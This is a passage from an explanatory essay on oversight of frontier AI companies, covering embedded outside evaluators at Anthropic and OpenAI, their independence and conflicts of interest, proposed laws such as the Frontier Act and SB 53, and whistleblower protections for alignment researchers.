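| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and one of them, SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish.

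OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a fair description of a first attempt, but OpenAI's chief executive had promised more than that in September.

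The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI made another promise about compute and broke it, these assessors would have no reason to look at the relevant records. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to have evaluators monitor measurements such as the share of research compute that goes to safety.

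Evaluators can face the same difficulty as NASA's safety staff, because they may depend on the company they check. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

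Anthropic's own proposals for legislation would deal with much of this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June 2026 framework would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. That requirement would presumably exclude Accenture. The framework would also have evaluators rated and assigned, so that companies could not shop for a lenient one.

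### Proposals for legislation

Dario Amodei went further in November 2026. He proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, Mathur reports. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop its successors. Amodei also wants a law to stop companies from training or using models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

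These principles set no share of staff or compute, but the thresholds could affect budgets more than a quota would, because they would give executives the same reason to fund alignment as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. The thresholds would work only if someone could tell whether alignment had improved enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. A weak test would let a company meet the thresholds while spending little on alignment, and the company would then have little reason to fund more ambitious work.

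In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour acting directly on how companies use their resources if slowing AI development becomes necessary. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could therefore respond to the incentives by using its chips to serve more customers, without giving alignment researchers anything.

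The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, partly overlaps with Amodei's proposals. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits of AI developers and let the government license independent organisations to assess them. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension would give researchers more time in an emergency, but it would come too late to help them prepare for one.

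Large companies may gain from such laws. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a developer with $100 million in revenue. The Frontier Act bases its requirements on a company's revenue and resources to avoid this. A quota is easier on small companies because it scales with company size, but 10% of a small company's chips may be too few for useful experiments.

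Companies could also benefit by writing the standards themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's September proposal to give leading laboratories antitrust protection so they could coordinate. He warned against rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to the Los Angeles Times. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but his concern is reasonable. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on what counts as safety work, they would probably choose a definition they already met. This is a good reason to have a regulator define the terms, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

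Any strong law also has to get past the president, who opposes binding rules for AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, so they would need many Republican votes. He sees signs that whistleblower protections at AI companies might attract that much support.

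### Protecting people who object

Outsiders know about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips because former OpenAI employees talked about it. Until May 2024, the company's exit agreements meant that former employees could lose their equity for criticising OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

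The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that went further, asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Giving an alignment team too little compute, for example, is not illegal.

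SB 53 has since protected some of these people in California. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so some alignment researchers may not be covered. Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

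A refused request for chips would seldom meet that standard. But if the company had made a compute commitment in its published framework, breaking it would violate the law, and an employee covered by SB 53 could report the violation to the attorney general with legal protection.

SB 53 protects employees less when they talk to outside evaluators, because a nonprofit such as METR is not a public authority. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they lost their jobs over such contacts, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's terms for Apollo do not solve this problem, because Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let an alignment researcher describe a shortage of compute without first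 telling the managers who caused it.
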